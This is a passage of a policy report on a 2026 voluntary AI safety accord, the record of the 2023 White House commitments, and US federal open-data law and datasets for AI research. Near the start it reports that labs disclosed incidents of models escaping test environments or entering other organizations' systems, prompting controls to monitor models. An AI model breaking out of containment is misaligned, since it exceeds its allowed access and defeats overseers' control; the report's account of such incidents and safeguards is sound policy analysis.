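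The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that prevent it from breaking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
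- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

The wording about break-ins responded to real events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments or into other organizations' systems. The companies therefore had reputations to repair, and they also had an interest in showing that they could manage without new laws. The accord states that putting the measures into law or regulation may eventually make sense. For now it creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

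It had no dates at first, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the following schedule (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company agreed to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls on its models | 31 December 2026 |
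| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Outsiders will be able to check some of these promises, such as whether a company has named its auditor and whether it published its plan by the end of December. The promise of a board meeting is weaker, since the companies only "will aim" to hold it by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

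The schedule is much less specific about the audits themselves. Stan points out that it sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against. The January standards are also internal. If each company writes its own, two companies could pass while meeting very different requirements, as two hospitals could under NIST's framework. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, and having those would make the audits far more useful.

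The auditor's independence is uncertain too. Each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that the clearinghouse proposal was meant to replace. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the four layers don't require anyone to publish the findings. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a reputable firm and giving it a narrow task.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, Duball reports. The accord provides none of these. It could still be useful if the audits reveal faults that the companies then fix, or if Congress later uses the four layers as a starting point for a law. The first deadline is in early December, so there are no results to judge it by yet.

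### What happened to the 2023 commitments

The voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023, and from Apple in 2024, give some idea of what to expect. They included promises to have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find weaknesses, to protect the models from theft, and to report on capabilities and risks. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. All the signatories of the 2026 accord except SpaceX had signed these earlier commitments.

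In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the others.

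The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The five companies that later signed the accord averaged about 71%:

(83.3 + 80.0 + 76.7 + 66.7 + 50.0) / 5 ≈ 71.3

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits its other results. Each company was scored on three questions, for 48 possible points in total, and no company got all three. The five companies that scored anything therefore earned at most ten points between them, or 20.8%.

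A company that scored zero on this commitment may still have protected its models. The companies had promised to protect the weights, not to publish how they did it, and a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that at least one company had published something on each of the three questions, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such models got the points automatically; the eight that did make them averaged 84%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the US center.

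The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may have helped companies keep their promises, but it is at least as likely that the forum's large, rich members already did more safety work and had more staff to write about it. The study can't show what any of the companies would have done if they had never signed.

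Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and allow the public to verify the results. The accord does better than the 2023 commitments on the first two, since it has dates and applies to companies that train or deploy frontier models. It has made little progress on public verification. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, so even the government will deal with them partly through their own association.

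### Claiming, following and being safer

A company can say it follows a standard without doing so, and following the standard may not make the company safer. Most of the evidence on AI concerns what companies say. Wang and colleagues asked for more detail, but they still relied on the companies' own accounts.

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, and later used a similar structure for its AI framework. In 2016 the polling firm Dimensional Research surveyed 338 American IT and security professionals for Tenable, a security company. About 29% said their organizations used the framework. Most of these had adopted it because they considered it good practice, while 29% said a business partner required it and 28% said a federal contract did. Business partners and government buyers thus influenced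 adoption within two years of publication, though the organizations' own judgment mattered more.

An organization that reported using the framework might have reorganized its security around it or read it once and compared it with what it already did, and the survey could not show which. In 2017 President Trump required federal agencies to use the framework, but private companies could still ignore it and did not have to report what they did.

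In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, interviewed 12 organizations that used the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework. They described benefits such as a better understanding of their risks, but the responsible agencies had not measured improvements across whole industries. In 2022, eight years after the framework was published, GAO reported that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The government did not know how many of the intended users had adopted the framework or whether it had prevented attacks.

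Adoption of the AI framework is hard to measure, as it was for its predecessor, because users don't have to register and there is no minimum level of compliance. Surveys can count the companies that say they use it, but those companies will have done very different amounts of work.

A certificate is better evidence that a company follows a standard than the company's own claim, because an outsider has checked. But certificates are hard to count. ISO's annual survey depends on voluntary reports from certification and accreditation bodies. Its count for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, fell from about 71,500 certificates in 2022 to about 48,700 in 2023, mainly because the Chinese figures were missing. There is no dependable worldwide total for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and such a total would combine certificates that cover a whole company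 with certificates that cover a single product.

Evidence on whether voluntary standards improve safety is mixed and comes mainly from other fields. The British government runs a basic cybersecurity certificate called Cyber Essentials, which it requires for some public contracts. The government reports that organizations with the certificate's controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference is probably because careful organizations, which would have made fewer claims anyway, are more likely to seek a certificate.

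The American chemical industry's experience was less encouraging. After the 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental principles that members had to accept. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared several thousand facilities from 1987 to 1996 and found that members of the program improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. In those years the program had no outside audits and no serious penalties, so a company could benefit from the shared reputation while leaving the improvements to others.

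The accord at least includes the outside auditors that Responsible Care lacked. But a similar study of its effects would be very difficult, because six companies are too few for a reliable comparison and their models change every few months. Researchers could more easily study the many ordinary businesses that use AI, comparing their complaints, errors and insurance claims before and after certification with those of similar firms that did not seek a certificate. A purchasing rule that applied only to contracts above a certain value would allow an even better comparison, since firms with contracts just above and just below it should otherwise be much alike.

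## How a federal dataset is chosen, prepared and published

Companies can ignore AI standards, but federal agencies have legal duties over their data. Since 2019, the Open, Public, Electronic, and Necessary (OPEN) Government Data Act has required agencies to list the data they hold and publish much of it in machine-readable formats. The bills in Congress would add to this process a way to choose data for AI and advice on how to prepare it.

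### What the law already requires

The act divides information into four categories, with different duties for each. The examples in the table concern an imaginary agency that measures rainfall.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Recorded information in any form | An email about a broken rain gauge |
| Data asset | A collection of data that an agency can group together | A table of daily readings from every gauge |
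| Public data asset | A data asset, or part of one, that the agency has released or may release | The same table, if the agency would give it to anyone who asked |
| Open government data asset | A public data asset that is machine-readable, in an open format and free of restrictions on reuse | The same table as a file that anyone can download and copy |

OMB, the White House budget office, took six years to issue guidance on how agencies should apply the act. The guidance, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (Young, 2025), came out in the last week of the Biden administration, and agencies are still implementing it. The Federal Housing Finance Agency published its *Open Data Plan* (2025) in response that August. *Implementing OMB M-25-05 in Wildland Fire Data Management* (Hannemann, 2026) sets out what the guidance requires of the agencies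 that fight wildfires.

An agency must enter each data asset in an inventory within 90 days of creating or identifying it. The inventory also covers data that the agency will never release, except data on national security systems, so a researcher can at least learn that a dataset exists and how to request it. Each entry contains metadata (information about the data), such as the name and definition of every variable. The agency posts the inventory on its website, and Data.gov, the government's data catalog, copies the entries automatically. The data themselves usually stay on the agency's site.

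To decide whether to release a data asset, officials first check that the law allows it. They also check whether the agency has already published the data, has a legal duty to publish them, or would release them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. If one of these applies, they weigh the public interest in release against risks to privacy, security, intellectual property and contracts. Young, who was OMB's director, told agencies that "in case of doubt, openness should prevail". If only part of a dataset is risky, the agency should remove as little as possible and consider publishing the rest.

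Agencies still have a lot of room to hold data back. The Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026) points out that OMB's guidance counts only structured data, such as tables and databases of images, as data assets, although the act has no such limit. Each agency decides whether a collection is structured enough and whether converting it to an open format is worth the cost. The act requires OMB to report every two years on how well agencies comply, but OMB had apparently never done so by May 2026. Outsiders can't tell how many datasets are missing from agencies' lists.

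### How the White House would choose datasets

OMB's guidance lets agencies prioritize data used to develop or test AI systems. But each agency sets its own priorities, and none has much reason to ask which datasets across the government would help AI research most. Section 201 of the U.S. Senate innovation bill would give that job to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The office would write a list of priorities for federal spending on public data for training and evaluating AI. It would have to favor data that advance new AI systems in the public interest, data from federally funded research, and data that private companies are unlikely to pay for. It would pick 20 datasets from the federally funded research. It would also consider 12 other matters, including threats to national security, usefulness to small businesses and whether the data represent the entire US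 population. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could comment before the office finished the list.

The preference for data that companies won't pay for makes economic sense. Suppose that two datasets would each cost $10 million to create. The first would be worth $12 million to one drug company, which would probably pay for it without help. The second would be worth $200,000 to each of 200 laboratories:

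200 × $200,000 = $40 million

The second dataset is worth four times its cost, but no single laboratory would spend $10 million to gain $200,000. The laboratories could share the cost, though each would prefer to let the others pay. Federal money therefore does more good if spent on the second dataset. But the office would have to guess whether companies would fund a dataset themselves, and a company that wanted free data would have a reason to say it would never pay.

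Section 201 provides no money for the datasets and sets no deadline for the list, although the office would have to report to Congress within a year on what it had learned. A committee of agencies could start projects to create or improve the chosen data, but would not have to. Parts of the text are also out of date. The office would have to consult an advisory committee on data for evidence building, which issued its final report in 2022, and the section cites President Biden's revoked executive order on AI.

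Section 201 would require a new or improved dataset to be listed in an agency's inventory, but this would not guarantee public access, because inventories also include data that outsiders can't download. The bill calls for "publicly available" data, so its sponsors clearly expect release, but the agency would still carry out the usual checks and could withhold information that failed them.

### Making data ready for AI

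Under the U.S. House of Representatives' data guidelines bill, H.R. 9341, NIST's voluntary guidelines on preparing data would cover six subjects.

| Subject | A question the guidelines might answer |
|---|---|
| Format and structure | Can a program read the table without guessing what each column contains? |
| Labeling and annotation | Who marks the clouds in a satellite image, and can software do part of the work? |
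| Quality evaluation | How many errors or gaps make a dataset unsuitable for AI? |
| Metadata and documentation | What does each value measure, and in what unit? |
| Maintenance | Who updates the data, and how do users learn about changes? |
| Availability | Can a program download all the public records automatically? |

Labeling can take the most work. If an expert needs two minutes to label an image, 100,000 images take about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. The bill therefore calls for guidance on automated labeling as well as expert labeling. Software can label images much faster, but someone still has to check a sample, because a model trained on wrong labels will learn the mistakes.

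The bill would bar NIST from moving money from its other programs to this work, which would protect the funding of NIST's laboratories and the US center. But it provides no new money and sets no date for the guidelines. Unless Congress funds them separately, NIST may write them slowly or not at all.

NIST could also run pilot programs, each lasting up to a year and no more than two at a time, to develop ways of checking datasets. It would favor fields that matter to national security and industrial competitiveness, such as biotechnology, and fields in which agencies already have AI-ready data. Starting with good data makes an early success more likely, but it would teach NIST less about the old, badly documented collections that need the most work.

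Detailed advice already exists, so agencies do not have to wait for NIST. The Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025) is mainly for the department's own bureaus, which publish more than 150,000 datasets on subjects such as population, trade and weather. The department wants its data to be "machine-understandable" as well as machine-readable, so that a program can work out what a number means.

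An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a bureau publishes the following table of households and monthly rents in two counties as a PDF.

| County | 2024 households | 2024 rent | 2025 households | 2025 rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 12,400 | 910 | 12,650 | −999 |
| Birch | 8,100 | 780 | 8,050 | 805 |

A person can read this easily enough. A program first has to extract the table from the PDF, which can introduce errors, and then separate the years from the quantities in the column headings. The −999 is a code for a missing figure. A program that did not know this would calculate Alder's average rent over the two years like this:

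(910 − 999) / 2 = −44.5

Following the department's advice, the bureau would publish the same information as a plain text file with one row for each county and year.

| county_id | county | year | households | median_rent_usd | rent_note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | Alder | 2024 | 12400 | 910 | |
| 001 | Alder | 2025 | 12650 | | too few responses |
| 002 | Birch | 2024 | 8100 | 780 | |
| 002 | Birch | 2025 | 8050 | 805 | |

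The missing rent is now blank, with the reason beside it. When the 2026 figures arrive, the bureau can add two rows without changing the columns, so programs that use the file will keep working. The bureau would define each column in a separate file, along with margins of error and an explanation of who collected the data and how. It would also give each version a permanent identifier, so that a developer can find out which version of the figures a model was trained on.

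The Department of Commerce recommends that bureaus consider Croissant, a metadata format that lets common AI software load a dataset with a few lines of code. Three popular sites for AI developers already used it for 400,000 datasets when the department wrote its advice. But Croissant does not directly match DCAT-US 3.0, the format that OMB requires for agency inventories. An agency that wants to satisfy both OMB and AI developers may have to write two descriptions of each dataset and update them together.

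The department also recommends against relying on statistics that an AI model produces from its training data. A chatbot that answers this way may give an old or invented figure for a town's population. Looking up the current figure when someone asks is more reliable, but it requires an automated connection to the agency's data. For this use, a fast, stable connection may be the most valuable improvement an agency can make, even if nobody trains a model on its files.

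### Protecting the people in the data

Removing names from a dataset does not always hide the people in it. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, compared news stories about accidents with hospital records that Washington State sold without patients' names. She used details in the stories, such as a person's age and the date of the accident, to find the matching record in 35 of 81 cases.

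OMB uses the term "mosaic effect" for the danger that harmless pieces of information will reveal something sensitive when someone combines them. Before each release, agencies must consider what else is public, from any source, and reassess the risk. AI makes this harder because it can compare thousands of documents with little effort, so a release that was reasonably safe in 2013 may no longer be safe.

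The House Science Committee's *Amendment to H.R. 9341* (2026) would add references to the Privacy Act of 1974 and the E-Government Act of 2002 to the House data bill, which did not mention privacy law as introduced. The committee adopted the amendment by voice vote and approved the bill 29–0.

An agency can add random noise to each statistic before publishing it. Differential privacy is a mathematical approach that limits how much the published figures can reveal about any one person. The agency chooses a privacy parameter, ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives people more protection but requires more noise.

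The simplest case is a count of people. Adding or removing one person changes the count by 1, and the agency can hide that change with noise from a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones are rare. The standard deviation of this noise, a measure of the typical error, is √2/ε:

With ε = 1, the typical error is √2 / 1 ≈ 1.4 people

With ε = 0.1, the typical error is √2 / 0.1 ≈ 14 people

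In a county of 50,000 people, an error of 14 is about 0.03% and makes no practical difference. On a city block with 20 residents, the same error is 70%, and the noise has a 7% chance of pushing the block's count below zero.

The extra noise does protect privacy better. Suppose an observer knows every record except one and thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbor is in the data. With ε = 1, the published count could raise the observer's confidence to 73% at most. With ε = 0.1, it could raise it only to about 52.5%.

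Noise also builds up when users add figures together. If the county consists of 2,500 blocks with 20 people each, and a user adds up the noisy block counts, the errors partly cancel out. With ε = 0.1, the typical error in the total is still about 700 people:

√2,500 × 14.1 ≈ 700

The agency could avoid this by publishing a separate county count with an error of only 14. But every resident would then appear in two published figures, and the combined privacy parameter would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. An agency therefore has to decide in advance which figures matter most. The Census Bureau faced this choice when it used a related method for the 2020 census. It added noise to the counts for small areas but published each state's total population exactly.

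OMB requires agencies that add noise to explain the method, its effect on how people can use the data, and the range of uncertainty around each altered figure. They must also state that they altered the data only for privacy, and explain how users can access the originals. With ε = 0.1, the 95% range for a count is about 30 people either way, more than the block's whole population. A developer who left out these ranges when training a model would be treating noisy figures as exact.

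The agency can publish its method and its value of ε without weakening the protection. It has to keep the random numbers secret, because anyone who had them could subtract the noise and recover the true counts.

### Checking for security risks

Some data are dangerous even though they contain no personal information. Measurements of how mutations help a virus infect human cells can be useful for designing vaccines, but a model trained on them might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. For this reason, the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. If an agency published a large, well-labeled collection of such data, other developers could more easily train a model on it.

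OMB's guidance excludes data on national security systems and lets agencies withhold other data that would create a security risk. To test for the mosaic effect, agencies consider what someone could learn by combining a dataset with other information. With biological data, the greater worry is that an AI model could find a pattern in the dataset and apply it to a virus nobody has studied. Officials could miss this danger even if they reviewed every record and found each one harmless.

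Security is not one of the six subjects the House data bill covers, although the bill's pilot programs would favor biotechnology. Section 201 of the Senate bill would at least have the White House office consider threats to national security when it chooses datasets. Some biosecurity researchers have proposed sorting biological data by risk and restricting only the most dangerous. Most genetic data could then stay open, but officials would need to assess a dataset's risk before publishing it, since they can't recall copies afterward.

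Section 201 would also forbid data sharing with certain countries. The commerce secretary would choose them after consulting the defense, state and energy secretaries and the director of national intelligence. A country would qualify if its conduct harmed American national security or foreign policy.

It is hard to see how this ban would apply to data that anyone can download. An open government data asset must be free of restrictions that impede its use, and OMB says these include user registration and blocking by location. If the ban means no one in a listed country may obtain the data, agencies would have to ask users who they are, and the data would no longer be open. Even then, a user could hide their location or get a copy from someone elsewhere.

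The ban might instead cover only direct arrangements between governments, such as an agreement to exchange research data. That reading would allow public downloads but would do little to keep a published dataset from a foreign laboratory. The bill does not define "data sharing", so agencies would have to choose between the two readings.

Banning some users from a dataset works better when the government already checks who requests access. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health stopped institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from using its controlled-access repositories, which hold sensitive data such as human genomes. Researchers already had to apply for these data, so the agency could refuse applications from those countries without affecting its public datasets.

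### Open release or controlled access

The government has several ways to provide data that are too sensitive for public download or too large for most researchers to use on their own computers.

| Route | Who can use it | What they get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | Anyone | A copy of the data | Data.gov has listed datasets since 2009 |
| National AI Research Resource | American researchers and teachers with approved projects | Computing time, datasets and AI models | Pilot since January 2024 |
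| National Secure Data Service | Approved researchers and agencies | Help with finding, linking and using confidential data | Demonstration project under a 2022 law |
| Genesis Mission | Energy Department laboratories and approved partners | Supercomputers, AI models and scientific data on one platform | President Trump launched it in November 2025 |

The statistical agencies already have a working system for sharing confidential data. A researcher finds a dataset in the catalog and applies to use it. If the agency approves the project, the researcher analyzes the data in a secure facility or over a secure connection. Staff check that the results do not reveal information about a person or business before any results leave the secure environment.

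Checking results before they leave a secure system is much harder when the result is an AI model. Staff can inspect a table of averages in an afternoon, but a trained model may contain millions or billions of numbers that a reader can't interpret. Models can also memorize parts of their training data and repeat them later. An agency could let a researcher train a model on medical records but keep the model inside the secure system, or require the researcher to add noise during training, though either choice makes the model less useful.

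The National AI Research Resource is mainly for researchers who lack computing power, though one part of the pilot deals with sensitive data. Under section 201, agencies could supply the resource with datasets they create or improve. The White House office would also have to recommend ways for the National Science Foundation to set up secure computing for restricted federal data. The pilot has no firm legal basis, but the House Science Committee has approved, also by 29–0, a bill to establish the resource in law.

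The National Secure Data Service is still a demonstration project, which Congress authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act. The National Science Foundation is using it to test ways to link data from different agencies without exposing the people in them. Section 201 would require agencies to follow the same technology and privacy standards. If the project succeeds, it could make available combinations of data, such as health and employment records, that no agency would publish.

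The Genesis Mission is the most ambitious of these programs. In an executive order, Trump told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data so that researchers can train AI models for science. The order requires the department to vet outside users and protect the data. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. NIST joined in August 2026 with two projects, run by its centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

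Controlled access protects sensitive data, but it also lets officials decide who benefits. A large company with an agreement may get useful scientific data years before a small competitor. If the dataset is public, the small company needs no one's permission, and other scientists can check either company's results. Agencies therefore have good reason to publish ordinary data, such as rainfall records, openly, as the law already presumes, even if they also keep a copy on a secure platform. They have equally good reason to reserve controlled access, which adds cost and delay, for data that could do real harm.

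### Keeping data available

A published dataset needs regular maintenance because sensors fail, survey questions change, and agencies find old mistakes. The Department of Commerce advises its bureaus to update the documentation with every release, keep a record of changes and, if possible, give the date of the next update. Without that record, a model might treat the effect of a changed survey question as a real change in what the survey measures.

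The OPEN Government Data Act requires agencies to keep their inventories current, but not to keep a dataset online permanently. The Federal Records Act protects the government's official records, but agencies mark only 1–3% of them for permanent preservation. According to the Congressional Research Service, an agency may treat the file on its website as a convenience copy and remove it while keeping the official record elsewhere. Agencies must give adequate notice before they end an important information product, a duty Young repeated in the 2025 guidance.

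That duty became important within weeks. In late January 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took down web pages and datasets, including results from a national survey of teenagers' health, to comply with an executive order on gender. Doctors for America, a physicians' group, sued, arguing in part that the agency had not given proper notice. In February a federal judge ordered the government to restore pages that the group's members relied on.

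The number of datasets listed on Data.gov also fell by about 2,000 in the days after Trump's inauguration, but this is weak evidence of deliberate removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the count can change because of software errors, duplicate entries or missing metadata. Because Data.gov mostly holds links, a dataset may still be on an agency's website after its entry has gone, and an entry may remain after the agency has removed the data. Someone has to check each agency's site to find out which data has disappeared.

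Outside groups have helped preserve federal data. Harvard Law School's library copied more than 311,000 datasets linked from Data.gov in 2024 and 2025, and the Data Rescue Project tracks removals. These archives protect against the loss of existing files, but they can't supply new data.

Several federal series have stopped since then. In May 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration ended updates to its database of weather disasters that cost at least $1 billion. The old figures, which went back to 1980, stayed online. Climate Central, a non-profit, hired the scientist who had led the work and resumed the series that autumn. In September the Department of Agriculture announced the end of its annual reports on household food security, which dated from the 1990s. Those reports used a large national survey, which would be much harder for a non-profit to replace than a database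 of disaster costs.

Neither section 201 nor the House data bill would prevent such losses. The White House office would recommend ways to maintain good datasets, and NIST's guidelines would cover upkeep, but an agency could ignore both. A bill introduced in 2017 would have made agencies give public notice and a reason before removing certain datasets, but Congress took no further action on it. That bill also dealt only with data already online. If an agency skips a survey for a year, it can't collect reliable answers for that year later.

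## Whether released government data helps AI research

Agencies spend money and staff time preparing datasets and keeping them available. The benefit to AI research depends on whether opening the data leads more people to use them, and whether the extra use produces better research or research on more subjects. When the government pays to create new data, the benefit also depends on whether someone else would have collected them anyway.

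Download counts can show that use has risen, but they don't measure the quality of the research. A successful AI model shows that public data can lead to good research, but not how the research would have gone if the data had been private. An agency that already has the data only has to compare the benefits of release with the cost of preparing the files and the risks of publishing them, because it no longer matters who else might have paid for the data.

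### Protein structures, weather records and handwriting

The Protein Data Bank is probably the best-known example of public data behind an AI breakthrough. Proteins carry out most functions in living cells, and their shapes largely determine what they can do. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and had nearly 200,000 by 2022, according to *Protein Data Bank*, a review of its holdings and users. American, European and Japanese organizations now jointly run it.

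Google DeepMind used these structures to train AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence and earned its lead developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, a paper on the archive's European branch, argues that AlphaFold would have been impossible without the archive, and cites an estimate that repeating all the experiments would cost about $19 billion. The archive has an obvious interest in such claims, but *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, which describes a later version of the model, reports that all the scientific data used to train and test it came from public sources.

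*FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* puts the archive's budget at about $5 million a year, so $19 billion would pay to run it for 3,800 years. Nearly all the money went to the experiments, many of which governments funded. The archive also had advantages that most datasets lack. It adopted a common file format in 1976, and journals and funding agencies came to require researchers to deposit their structures.

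Even so, AlphaFold came almost 50 years after the archive opened. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* notes that it does worse on proteins that have few known relatives or vary a great deal, such as antibodies. New experiments on those proteins would probably help more than additional structures of familiar kinds. The developers also needed secret data to show that AlphaFold worked, which they did in a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had found but not yet published.

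Public data also made AI weather forecasting possible, though Europe deserves much of the credit. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a model trained on 39 years of data from ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces for the EU's Copernicus programme. ERA5 combines past observations from satellites, weather stations, ships and aircraft with a physics model to estimate hourly atmospheric conditions worldwide. GraphCast beat the centre's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Huawei trained its own forecasting model on the same 39 years of data.

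American satellites supplied many of the observations in ERA5. In December 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration began using forecasting models it had built from GraphCast and adjusted with its own data. American forecasters therefore benefited from a European dataset that American observations had helped to create. The case supports paying for long-term observations and for combining them into one consistent record. It is weaker evidence that a country must publish its own data for its companies to do well, since Google and Huawei both used Europe's.

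NIST produced the data for the third case itself. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) describes how NIST collected handwriting from Census Bureau field staff in the late 1980s and early 1990s. NIST later added samples from high school students. Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun turned part of this collection into MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of digits that became one of the most widely used tests in machine learning.

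NIST's own version had a serious flaw as a test. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the training images came from census employees and the test images from students. If a program did badly, its developers could not tell whether it was poor at reading digits or had not been trained on teenagers' handwriting. The three researchers put writing from both groups into each set, but kept each person's writing in only one set. They also centered the digits and scaled them to a standard size.

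The rest of NIST's collection, which contained letters as well as about 400,000 digits, attracted far less attention than MNIST. *EMNIST* (2017) repackaged it in MNIST's format more than 20 years after NIST released it. The two sets of images had the same origin and legal status, so convenience probably explains much of the difference in use. Digits are also an easier problem to start with, so convenience can't explain all of it.

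MNIST also had documentation problems, since nobody kept an exact record of how the researchers had processed the images. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, worked out the steps by matching each digit to its original, and recovered 50,000 test images that had never circulated. They used these to check whether 25 years of testing on the same 10,000 images had made the published results misleading. The error rates were slightly off, but the ranking of methods mostly stayed the same. That is reassuring about old public tests, but less so about today's language models, which can train on the test questions.

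These successes say little about the average dataset, because people tell the stories of datasets that they already know were useful. Suppose an agency spends $20,000 on preparing each dataset, and one of them leads to a discovery worth $50 million while the others lead to nothing. If there were 1,000 datasets, the program cost $20 million and was an excellent investment:

$50 million − (1,000 × $20,000) = $30 million gained

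If there were 10,000, it was a waste of money:

$50 million − (10,000 × $20,000) = $150 million lost

The success story would be the same whether or not releasing government data generally helps AI research. Judging the program requires counting the failures too, or comparing open data with similar data that were not open.

### Cheaper satellite images

The Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed the program to a private company, which charged $4,400 per image and banned buyers from sharing. When the government took it back in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could give images to one another. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) used this change to measure how access affects research.

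Nagaraj and colleagues estimated that a typical Landsat study needed at least six images, two for each of three places, to show how those places had changed. The cost of such a study fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had the images. They then collected about 24,000 Landsat papers published up to 2005 and used software to identify the places studied in each.

The number of papers rose quickly after 1995, but it might have done so anyway, as interest in the environment grew and the web spread. The researchers therefore divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles on each side and compared two groups. Because of clouds and technical faults, some blocks had many good images by 1985 and others had few. Cheaper access should have led to more research on the blocks with many images. An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose the well-covered group went from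 10 papers a year to 40, and the poorly covered group from 10 to 20:

(40 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 20

The 10 extra papers in the poorly covered group represent the growth that would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of better access is the remaining 20 papers.

In the real data, better access roughly tripled the number of papers per block. The number of papers with more than 100 citations rose sixfold, but this estimate is based on far fewer papers, an average of about one per 500 blocks each year. The results held when the researchers left out China, where science was growing fast, and when they used other papers in Earth and environmental science as the comparison.

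The method could overstate the effect because some scientists may have studied a well-covered place instead of a poorly covered one, which would shift research without adding to it. Cheaper images probably also led to some new research on poorly covered places, and the method understates the effect by treating that research as growth that would have happened anyway.

Access also seems to have changed who did the research and what they studied. Papers by teams that had not used Landsat before 1995 covered 3,982 places that no earlier paper had examined, compared with 1,965 for teams with an experienced member. Newcomers wrote more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to cover a new place. They also introduced more new terms per paper (2.49 against 1.73), some of them from research on a freshwater snail that spreads disease in China. Nagaraj and colleagues present these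 results as descriptive because they did not use the two groups of blocks to test what caused the changes.

This is good evidence that better access to valuable data leads to more and better research. The satellites were already in orbit, so it isn't evidence about who would have paid for them. It also concerns ordinary science, which often needed only a few images. Buying 10,000 images to train an AI model would have cost $25 million, at $2,500 each.

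The US Geological Survey removed that obstacle in 2008 by making the Landsat images free online. It had never sold more than about 25,000 in a year, but users had downloaded over a million by the end of 2009. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* describes a rapid expansion of scientific and practical uses, and credits the policy with encouraging Europe to open its own satellite data. Downloads exaggerate the gain because people take more of something when it is free, but a fortyfold increase is too large to dismiss.

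### Gene sequences under private restrictions

Genetics allows the opposite comparison, between open data and data that a company restricted. The public Human Genome Project posted its sequences online within 24 hours. Its private rival, Celera, published a draft of the genome in 2001 but restricted the genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could study them for free for non-commercial purposes. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a license. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003.

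Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, examined 1,682 such genes. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and laboratories used about 3% of the 1,682 genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4% of the others.

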